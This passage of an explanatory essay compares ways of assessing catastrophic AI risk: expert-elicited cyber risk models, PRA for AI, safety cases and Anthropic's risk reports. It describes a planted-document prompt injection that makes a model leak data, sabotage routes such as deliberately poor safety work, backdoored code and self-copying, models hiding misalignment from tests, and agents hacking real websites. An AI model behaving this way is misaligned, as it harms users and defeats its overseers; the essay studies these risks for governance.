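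Nine cybersecurity specialists supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each gave a best guess and a range for every factor at several levels of AI ability. They then discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and estimated again. SaferAI estimates that this exercise cost about $10,000 and took about eight weeks. Because of that expense, it tried using language models to simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios, with one human specialist checking for implausible answers.

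In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were close to the humans'. The models gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, which made their total risk lower, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They were also more confident than the humans, though nobody knows which group's estimates were closer to the truth. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their totals are lower and their ranges narrower than a human panel would have given.

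In the last step, SaferAI's researchers combine the estimates. They turn each range into a probability curve. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, they use Beta distributions for probabilities, which only cover values between 0 and 1. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's curves, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times for each expert. Pooling the results preserves the experts' disagreements. If half of them put an attack's success rate near 1% and half near 9%, the pooled result has a cluster around each figure, whereas averaging their answers first would give about 5%, which none of them believes.

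### What the cyber models showed

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI available in late 2025 raised risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They had chosen only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the two without an increase are the more surprising result. Their estimates were much higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

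All four factors contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario. AI didn't consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse. Of the fourteen tactics, the three that gained most were getting into a system, running malicious code, and doing the final damage, such as encrypting a victim's files.

In the ransomware scenario that the human specialists estimated, SaferAI also found that attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges than at moving between machines. With late-2025 AI, the order reversed. A company could use a result like this to decide which defences to improve, but could not get it from a rating of "moderate risk". However, SaferAI calculated the reversal from nine people's judgements, and nobody has observed it in real attacks.

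The specialists also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI models, the ones a regulator would most need to decide about. Once an AI model can do all the tasks, the method needs harder tests to distinguish it from a more capable successor. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, so a regulator couldn't yet use those figures to hold a developer to a limit.

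### A broader and rougher method

SaferAI's researchers examined a few scenarios in detail, while Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment chose breadth. They think developers repeatedly test for the same few well-known dangers, and they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their framework, PRA for AI, starts from a list of a system's "aspects" in four categories, which are the AI model's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and consider what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, when the AI model succeeds at something it shouldn't do, and from incompetence, when it fails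 at something it should. The two can combine, as when an AI model that plans well but doesn't foresee side effects carries out an unsafe plan efficiently. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of aspects, since knowledge of software flaws, for example, is more dangerous in a system that has privileged access to a network.

Assessors then trace a path from the aspect to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI model can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the AI model stores it. Later, a user asks a routine question, and the AI model retrieves the planted text and follows the instructions, which leaks confidential data to a stranger. Assessors can also start with the leaked data and work backwards to find what would have made the leak possible. Working in both directions helps them notice paths they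 would miss by working in only one.

For each path, assessors choose a severity level from 1 to 6, where 6 is a global catastrophe, and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The top likelihood level covers odds of 1 in 10 or higher, and the bottom one covers odds below 1 in a trillion. To find the likelihood, assessors can multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If they judge these to be 1 in 2, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 1,000. This figure is imprecise, but each likelihood level covers a wide enough range that moderate errors often make little difference. A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

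For every path, assessors must also record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, the likely biases, and how far the estimate would move if an important assumption were wrong. Team members first make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion.

Keeping the highest estimate guards against complacency, but it makes the result harder to compare with a limit on expected harm, which requires a best estimate. The summary for each group of aspects also shows only the worst scenario. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%, yet the summary would show the same risk level as for a single scenario. A second table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could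 notice the problem there.

Wisakanto and colleagues put the method into a spreadsheet, which was still an early test version when they described it. Specialists who reviewed the work liked how it breaks down scenarios and records uncertainty, but wanted assessors to do exercises to train their judgement before they start. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the question of how consistent the assessments are to later studies. Consistency matters for their proposal because a regulator could hardly enforce a limit if two competent teams gave the same AI model very different risk levels.

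### Asking for the total directly

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher whom Touzet and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, doubts that all this multiplication improves the answer. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, he suggested describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them to estimate the median yearly damage. He guessed that their answers would be more accurate than a total built from many small estimates, especially if the experts knew more about the model than its scores on two tests. He gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model whose likely effect he thought was hard to predict from its benchmark scores.

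Roger's main worry was that the formula leaves out factors that could change the total enormously. If attacks become very profitable, far more people will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Attackers may already have hit the easiest targets, so extra attempts may bring in less. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they may not fix them in time. AI might also enable new kinds of attack. Roger thought that experts would take at least some of these factors into account if asked for the total. A risk model that omits them to keep its procedure clear would give the wrong total, even though it would be easy to inspect.

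SaferAI's team replied that narrow questions are easier for experts and get them all to consider the same thing. Experts asked about a whole year's damage may each picture a different attack, and the organisers can't tell whether their answers differ because they disagree or because they understood the question differently. The team also cited a standard textbook on expert judgement, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 that support breaking questions down, but conceded that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of risk model.

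Roger didn't accept that easier agreement was an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every small question and still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the parts fit together. In his view, the organisers had settled that question themselves by choosing the formula, and their result hid a disagreement that readers ought to see. The team answered that the experts might have been imagining different scenarios. But it admitted that a mixture of interpretations might be useful, as a crowd's average guess can be, and that it had no good counterargument.

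The team's strongest reply was that it wants to know which factors produce the risk, as well as how much risk there is, so that developers and defenders know what to fix. A single total can't provide that. Experts could say what they think drives their estimates, but an explicit structure makes it clearer where they disagree. Roger had already agreed with part of this. He wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit calculations where possible, to help auditors. He also wanted better data on narrow questions to inform a broader judgement.

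The team conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation. Some experts had told the team that the test task had little to do with the attack step they were estimating. The team also agreed that its models were too static. It could add links between factors, such as profits and the number of attackers, but experts would then have to estimate each link's strength, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

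Neither side has tested its main claim. Nobody in the exchange had compared one group of experts' estimates for the parts of a cyber scenario with the same group's direct estimate of the total. SaferAI hopes to do so and to use the direct estimates to find unrealistic parts of its risk models, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. The comparison would be useful even before anyone knew which estimate was right. If the formula gave $400 million a year and the experts directly estimated $150 million, the organisers could ask them why the figures differed. The experts might say that companies would improve their defences, which the formula ignores. Learning which method is more accurate, however, would require comparing both estimates with the damage that later occurs.

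Roger and the team did agree about the loss of human control over an AI system. Murray and colleagues had intended their method to cover that danger, along with cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and harmful manipulation. But the team told Roger it was now taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

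## The case for written safety arguments

SaferAI's team turned to a more qualitative approach for loss of control, and supporters of safety cases favor one for catastrophic risks in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers adopted them. A safety case can include probabilities but doesn't have to.

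### The four parts

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and conditions of use. Suppose a developer wants to offer an AI model to the public and worries that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The claim is that the release won't raise the risk of a biological attack to an unacceptable level. The argument is that a novice would need help with several difficult steps, that the model would give this help only if its safeguards failed, and that they rarely fail. The evidence includes trials with novices and records of experts trying to defeat the safeguards. The conditions are that the model runs only on the developer's own computers and that the safeguards stay on. If the developer later lets anyone download the model, it needs a new case.

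A developer can publish a hundred pages of test results without explaining why they show that its system is safe. A safety case requires the developer to explain how each result supports the safety claim, so readers can challenge that reasoning. For example, a reader might accept that the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts in the tests but doubt that the testers were as persistent as a terrorist group would be.

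Supporters think written safety arguments suit AI because developers have no failure statistics but a lot of other evidence. To judge whether an AI model might turn against its developer, they can look at how they trained it, how it behaves in simulated situations, what they understand of its internal workings, and what happened with earlier models. There is no agreed formula for turning this evidence into a probability. An analyst estimating one would have to make up many of the inputs, whereas someone writing a safety argument can use the evidence as it is and explain how much weight each piece deserves. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme takes a similar approach to certifying submarines.

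A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Under if-then rules, a developer that does inadequate testing may have to add fewer safeguards, because it finds fewer of the dangers that require them. In a safety case, a missing test leaves the claim that the system is safe enough without support.

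The 2024 paper counts training as part of development, so a developer might owe this explanation before it trains an AI model as well as before it releases one. OpenAI put a training run on hold in August 2026, after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, this was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and OpenAI ran smaller tests in the meantime to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment here means that an AI model's goals and behaviour match what its developer intends. A safety case for that run would also have set out how much evidence was enough, and why.

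### Anthropic's first reports

Anthropic has published several long written safety arguments. Its safety policy committed it to write an "affirmative case" once its AI models passed a certain capability level. The case would identify the most immediate risks from AI models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a practice case, written before the policy required one.

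Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might, without anyone's instructions, do something that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. The company did not consider these two points sufficient, so it also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, endorsed the rating but doubted parts of the argument.

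Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they thought "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when they had only described the risk as they saw it.

In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a revised policy. The report covers the company's activities as a whole, including AI models that only its staff use, and rates four types of catastrophic risk.

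| Type of risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Rapid automated research, including research on AI | Very low |
| Chemical and biological weapons of known types | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The sabotage rating was mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable AI model. Anthropic claimed that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. It didn't think any one of these claims was enough, but concluded from all three that the chance of consistent dangerous goals was very low. In case that conclusion was wrong, Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to carry out long plans or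 to reason without leaving visible traces, which would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the existing safeguards.

Anthropic then applied these claims to eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, an AI model might deliberately do poor work throughout the company's safety research, plant weaknesses in code for later AI models to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers. For each pathway, Anthropic judged how often the AI model would have to misbehave, how difficult the misbehaviour would be, and whether each protection was weak, moderate or strong.

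An AI model could easily do poor work on purpose, but it would have to do so very often to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged that monitoring was a weak protection against this and relied mostly on its finding that Opus 4.6 was not inclined to do it. It also estimated that such behaviour was unlikely to make a given experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. Anthropic therefore does include numbers in these arguments where it thinks it has some basis for them.

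Part of Anthropic's reasoning was that Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which many people had used for demanding work without any sign of dangerous goals. Anthropic warned that it could not use this reasoning to declare all its future models safe, because the reasoning works only if the earlier model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. Readers can check these conditions for each new model the company releases, which would be much harder if Anthropic had published only the rating.

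### The August argument

By August 2026 Anthropic had two more capable AI models to assess, Mythos 5 and one for internal use it calls Model 2. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rebuilt the misalignment argument around eight claims.

It also defined its terms more carefully. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's long review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the AI model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. Honest mistakes don't count. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it arises in a broad enough range of situations that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it arises only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

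| | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat oversight without leaving evidence |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
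| 6 | It is somewhat likely that Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone has engineered on purpose is low |

Claims 2 to 6 fit into a formula. Anthropic divides misalignment that arises by accident into three types: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. The risk from each type is the probability *p* that it exists, multiplied by the harm *h* to expect if it does and by the share *u* of that harm that nobody prevents. The total is the sum over the three types:

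R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Anthropic estimates the terms of the formula in words. It has seen known misalignment, so *p* is high for that type, and Anthropic has to argue that the harm would be low (Claim 2) and that Anthropic would probably prevent the worst of it (Claim 5). For unknown pervasive misalignment, none of the eight claims puts a limit on the harm, and Anthropic is only somewhat confident of preventing it (Claim 6). The argument for this type therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that it is very unlikely to exist. For the context-dependent type, Anthropic relies on Claims 4 and 5, and it is less confident in Claim 4 than in Claim 3.

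Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it. That is a fair criticism of the formula as a calculation. The formula is still useful for organising an argument, because readers can see which claim the safety argument depends on for each type of misalignment.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier AI models and its alignment tests each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Its attempts to produce misaligned AI models on purpose and a review of the training each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" to arise by accident. Anthropic concludes from all four that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason.

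Claim 1 doesn't appear in the formula, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic often reasons that it has found no sign of a problem and would have found one if the problem existed. That reasoning would fail in several places at once if an AI model could hide its behaviour.

The last two claims extend the result to risks outside the formula. Anthropic uses Claim 7 to dismiss accidental misalignment that causes harm outside its eight pathways, and Claim 8 to set aside misalignment that a person or another AI system has engineered.

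### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain.

Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company is 99% sure its safety argument is sound. If it is sound, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 in 20. The overall chance is about 6 in 10,000, and most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If an incident reduces the company's confidence to 95%, the overall chance more than quadruples, to about 26 in 10,000, even though the company still considers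 1 in 10,000 the most likely figure.

The scale has no strict definitions, as Mowshowitz observes, so readers can't tell how big a change Anthropic meant. "Low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times. Anthropic was more specific about severity in February, when it prioritized forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more. The words are also easy to mix up. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of a document about Mythos 5 because it described the alignment risk as "low", while the main text had "very low".

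The scale also has no rule for adding risks together. A total can't be smaller than any of its parts, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", as in Claim 8, the overall risk must be at least "low". Mowshowitz therefore disputes that Anthropic's arguments could support "very low", with or without the incidents. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

In August Anthropic also changed one of its February ratings for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. In safety-case terms, one of the conditions of use had not held. Anthropic had named its safeguards as a reason for the February rating, so it was clear which conclusion had to change once the gap was discovered, but nobody had corrected the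 rating in the meantime.

### Looking for reasons to agree

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, objects that writing a safety argument encourages people to look for confirming evidence. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to run the tests they expect it to pass and to find innocent explanations for bad results. They may do this in good faith, and the finished argument can look thorough because it contains so much evidence that the system is safe.

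The problem is most serious when the evidence of safety is that the developer has seen nothing go wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer was to notice a problem. If it would notice nine times out of ten, seeing nothing cuts the odds of a problem to a tenth of what they were. If it would notice only half the time, the odds fall by half. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic overrates its chances of noticing. He writes that in one evaluation, its AI models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. By his account, the company found out only when events at OpenAI led it to look back through its records.

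Anthropic had already met a milder form of the problem. In February it reported that Opus 4.6 had shown some mildly concerning behaviour in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which an AI model runs a simulated vending business. The test was not designed to measure alignment. Anthropic published the result even though it counted against the company's own argument, so the company wasn't looking only for confirmation. Even so, Anthropic would not have predicted the behaviour from its main alignment tests.

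### Five claims at 95%

Even an unbiased author has to combine claims that are each only fairly certain. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the author is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so there is almost one chance in four that at least one is false. A reader who checks the claims one at a time may find each convincing and still trust the conclusion too much. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the author would have to be about 99% sure of each claim.

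If the claims aren't independent, the probability that they are all true could be anywhere from 75%, when no two can be false together, to 95%, when they are all true or all false together. An author who expresses probabilities only in words has no reason to do this calculation, and can easily call five claims "likely" and then call the conclusion "likely" too.

The 77% figure does not imply a 23% chance of disaster. If a claim is false, the argument no longer gives a good reason to believe the system is safe, but the system may still be safe. Some arguments also include backups. For example, if an AI model with dangerous goals has to get past two independent checks that each miss it 5% of the time, it gets past both once in 400 attempts.

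But checks can share a weakness, like the two pumps with one power supply. In Anthropic's August argument, the checks all depend on Claim 1. The February argument also had few backups, since Anthropic wrote that its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings were all "load-bearing" for most pathways.

### Arguments that look for their own faults

One reply to Leveson is to make the search for faults part of writing a safety argument. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. For each claim, the author has to list the possible defeaters, investigate them, and record which ones remain. An obvious defeater for "The tests found no dangerous goals" is that the AI model may have known it was being tested. The author then needs evidence about whether it knew, which more tests of the same kind wouldn't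 provide.

Anthropic does some of this. It trained models to be misaligned on purpose, to see how easily such behaviour arises and whether it stays hidden. In August it listed ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger. It also published Claude's review of the assessment. Mowshowitz complains, however, that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged. Listing possible flaws in an argument does little good unless the author becomes less confident when one goes unanswered. Anthropic did become less confident after the cybersecurity incidents, and raised its risk rating.

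Reading the August argument also left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk is low. He assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments, and he had expected better. Supporters of safety cases could fairly count this as a success, because a weak argument can only worry readers if the developer has to write it down.

Touzet and colleagues instead propose using risk models as an input to safety cases. They argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because people writing a safety case don't set out to find every important scenario or estimate each one's likelihood and severity. Under their proposal, analysts would do that work first, and the safety case's author would then use the results, alongside other evidence, to argue that the system is safe enough. This would make it harder to choose only convenient scenarios, and the author would have to defend the risk model's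 structure as well as its numbers.

The combination still needs a risk limit that the safety argument can show is met. Anthropic did not broadly slow its development when it raised its misalignment rating in August, according to Axios. It may have been right not to, but without strict definitions of "low" and "medium", outsiders can't tell how much higher the risk would have to be before the company would have to stop under its own argument.

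## The case against adopting engineering standards now

A formal standard would require a company to define "low" risk before claiming it. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes still think it is too early to demand a standard, because nobody knows enough to write a good one. Others, including several safety engineers, object that methods designed for power stations don't fit an AI model that people can use for almost anything.

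### Release early and revise often

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that nuclear analysts study only accidents that damage the reactor core, whereas AI risk has no such boundary. For chemical and biological weapons alone, a developer would need to know which steps AI could speed up for which weapons and attackers, how to recognise an AI model that can speed them up, and how to stop attackers from using or stealing that model. Good evidence on these questions may not be available until dangerous AI models exist. Karnofsky thinks agreed methods for the full range of AI risks could take decades to develop, as they did in other industries.

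People with the same worry have reached opposite conclusions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI until researchers have good grounds to believe they can continue without catastrophe, which could also take decades. Other people want to postpone regulation and let AI development go on without restrictions. Karnofsky finds both ideas unrealistic if the wait would last decades.

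Karnofsky would rather have companies treat risk management as they treat software, by publishing a rough version, using it and fixing what goes wrong. He saw this already happening with if-then rules. Google DeepMind described its first set as exploratory, and OpenAI labelled its own "Beta". Karnofsky expects such documents to be poorly explained and justified at first. He asks critics to look instead at how often companies revise them, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

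Governments can't revise laws so easily, because every change means a new political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests that legislators require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His proposal would give both companies a lot of freedom, which is a reason to check it against later events.

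### Fourteen months later

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its safety policy. In February 2026, when the company released the policy's third version, he published a frank account of that work, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Revision was slow, taking a year of effort after Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025. He had thought of the original policy as a "v1" and hadn't expected people to treat it as binding promises that would be very difficult to change. But they had some reason to, since one critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.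 Anthropic calls the policy a "living document", and in version 3.1 it stressed that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. That freedom gives outsiders little assurance, because the company may also loosen the policy when it becomes expensive to follow.

Karnofsky's best evidence against strict early rules is that they put pressure on the people who assess risk. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it declared that an AI model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But his account supports a different remedy at least as well as his own. If a company has so much to lose from an honest answer, someone outside it could decide whether its AI model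 has crossed the threshold.

The size of the risk that AI models will help people make chemical and biological weapons was an open question in 2024 and remained one. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against such help because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time.

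Karnofsky's approach improved documentation within two or three years, at least at Anthropic. The company wrote a report to justify the new protections, and Karnofsky noticed that staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard then had to consider how they would explain it in the next update. Anthropic continued this work in its 2026 risk reports. But the approach has not produced mature methods. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, wrote in February 2026 that nobody could yet build full safety cases that scale to AI models much more advanced than today's.

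Iteration also works less well for catastrophes than for products. If a chatbot gives bad answers, its customers complain within days. But if a company's risk model omits a way to cause an epidemic, nobody may notice until someone uses it. Without early feedback, a company may revise its risk model often without improving it. It therefore needs critics who can find mistakes before they lead to a catastrophe, and those critics need detailed documents.

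Karnofsky's argument doesn't count against early risk models either, because they can also start rough. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a report on a meeting of experts in Oxford, recommends starting with imperfect versions now. It recommends numerical estimates where the evidence allows, and a systematic set of scenarios where the error ranges are too wide. It argues that cybersecurity suits numerical estimates because companies already report attacks and because AI will probably cause minor harm there before major harm. Analysts could correct their estimates in the meantime.

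### No parts list

One objection is that the methods don't fit AI. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) requires a list of the ways each part can fail. Analysts can write one for a pump, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that AI models can fail in ways that hide the error, and that nobody can read the logic behind their answers.

Analysts also get the wrong answer when they treat linked events as independent, as with the two pumps on one power supply. Suppose an attack needs an AI model that can both write malicious software and help it escape detection, and an analyst gives the next model a 10% chance of having each skill. If the skills are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. If the same training produces both or neither, the chance is 10%. *Open Problems* warns that such skills probably improve together, although most current risk models treat their inputs as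 independent. A risk model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check for links, so 5 inputs have 10 pairs and 10 inputs have 45.

Analysts can represent these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. But an event that depends on *n* yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of their 2ⁿ combinations. Three conditions require 8 probabilities, and ten require 1,024, far more than a panel of experts could sensibly estimate. A standard network also can't include feedback, such as defenders responding to attacks.

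This is a serious objection to a single precise result, but analysts can respond by calculating the extremes. In the example, they could publish both 1% and 10% and say which assumption produces each. Rasmussen's team had a similar problem with common-cause failures in WASH-1400, and the NRC kept the method after reviewers pointed this out. The comparison is limited, though, because reactor engineers could at least look for a shared power supply, while an AI developer may have no way to find out which abilities have a common source.

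### Safe for what?

An engineer with a full parts list would still ask what the system is for. Heidy Khlaaf worked on safety audits of nuclear plants and on system safety at OpenAI before becoming chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that there is no standard way to assess "general" safety. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, puzzle-solving scores can't show that an AI model is safe for choosing military targets.

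Other safety specialists see the same difficulty. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) find that general-purpose AI can fall outside the limits of assurance methods designed for a specific context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that existing standards assume a high degree of control over a system, which people give up when they hand it tasks such as diagnosis or driving. The think tank New Lines Institute (2026) concludes that today's general-purpose models can't meet the requirements for safety-critical work, mainly because they are unreliable, they are hard to interpret, and operators can't intervene in their internal workings.

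Engineering standards set a high bar. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Safety Integrity Levels, which specify how reliably a safety function must work when needed. Level 1 allows it to fail up to 10% of the time, and Level 4 up to 0.01%. To be 95% confident of meeting these limits by testing alone, an engineer needs about 30 independent trials without a failure for Level 1 and about 30,000 for Level 4. The trials must also resemble real use, so the engineer has to know what that use will be. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which draws on the engineering of critical systems, warns that everyday techniques don't scale up to this kind of confidence and that the field lacks the theories needed to assure an AI model's behaviour.

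Khlaaf and Myers West therefore defend engineering standards. They object to what AI companies have put in their place, such as "safety cases" meant to show that an AI model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or setting a numerical limit. They want defined uses, established testing methods, and risk limits that elected representatives, courts and civil society help to set. They accept that agreeing on the limits could take years or decades, which is similar to Karnofsky's estimate for mature methods. But they reject improvised standards in the meantime, at least for military and other critical systems.

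Defining an AI model's approved uses would help a hospital or an army decide whether to adopt it. It helps less with the catastrophes that developers now assess, because a terrorist will ignore the approved uses, and an AI model acting against its instructions might too. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem that differs from a safety hazard, and they regard much of the talk of existential risk as speculative. Someone who takes these dangers seriously can define the scenario instead, as Murray and colleagues did when they specified the attacker, target and method for each cyberattack they considered. This gives experts a definite question to answer, but the result covers only those attacks.

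### Numbers from an interested party

A company that stands to gain from a low risk estimate can choose the scenarios, experts and formula, then publish a figure that looks scientific. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies already do something similar when they set their own risk limits without independent scrutiny. Some specialists at the workshop behind *Open Problems* doubted that the available data justified detailed risk models, which can give a "false sense of accuracy" when their results depend on weakly supported assumptions. Many current methods may also give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios, and a company could present that figure as the total risk.

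*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly. Companies infer it from test scores and attempts to defeat safeguards, and Kasirzadeh asks whether the result measures the right thing and whether different assessors would reach the same one. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and she found no rigorous justification for these figures. She also noted that the policy covered AI models one at a time. If ten models each had an independent 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, each would pass a 1% limit, but their combined yearly chance would be about 2%.

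Kasirzadeh wants a wider range of experts to revise companies' frameworks, other methods to cover the gaps in measurement, and regulation that holds developers responsible, particularly when they wrongly classify a dangerous AI model as safe. She doesn't conclude that companies should stop measuring risk.

A company that calls a risk "very low" without giving numbers has still made assumptions about how many people will try to misuse its AI model and whether its safeguards could all fail together. *Open Problems* argues that building a risk model exposes such assumptions and shows where evidence is missing, even before anyone adds numbers. It also recommends building several risk models with different structures. If one predicts $100 million of damage a year and another $400 million, but both show that the same safeguard would help most, the developer knows to start with that safeguard.

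Specialists also contested WASH-1400's numbers, and the correction depended on a congressman who raised doubts, reviewers who could study the work, and a regulator willing to withdraw its endorsement. The false-authority objection is therefore strong when a company uses its own unreviewed figure to reassure the public, but much weaker when the company publishes the figure with its range and assumptions and someone else decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West find this division of labour in the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate the risk but not decide whether to accept it.

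### Where the views part

All sides want better evidence, but they disagree about how much companies should have to disclose. Karnofsky tolerates early documents that explain too little. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that corporate secrecy, made worse by military classification, prevents scrutiny. *Open Problems* favours tiered disclosure.

Researchers also disagree about how to deal with scenarios missing from a risk model. Khlaaf and Myers West would narrow the problem by defining a specific use for the AI system, while Wisakanto and colleagues would search for scenarios as widely as possible and accept rougher estimates. *Open Problems* notes that there is no objective test of when a list of scenarios is long enough.

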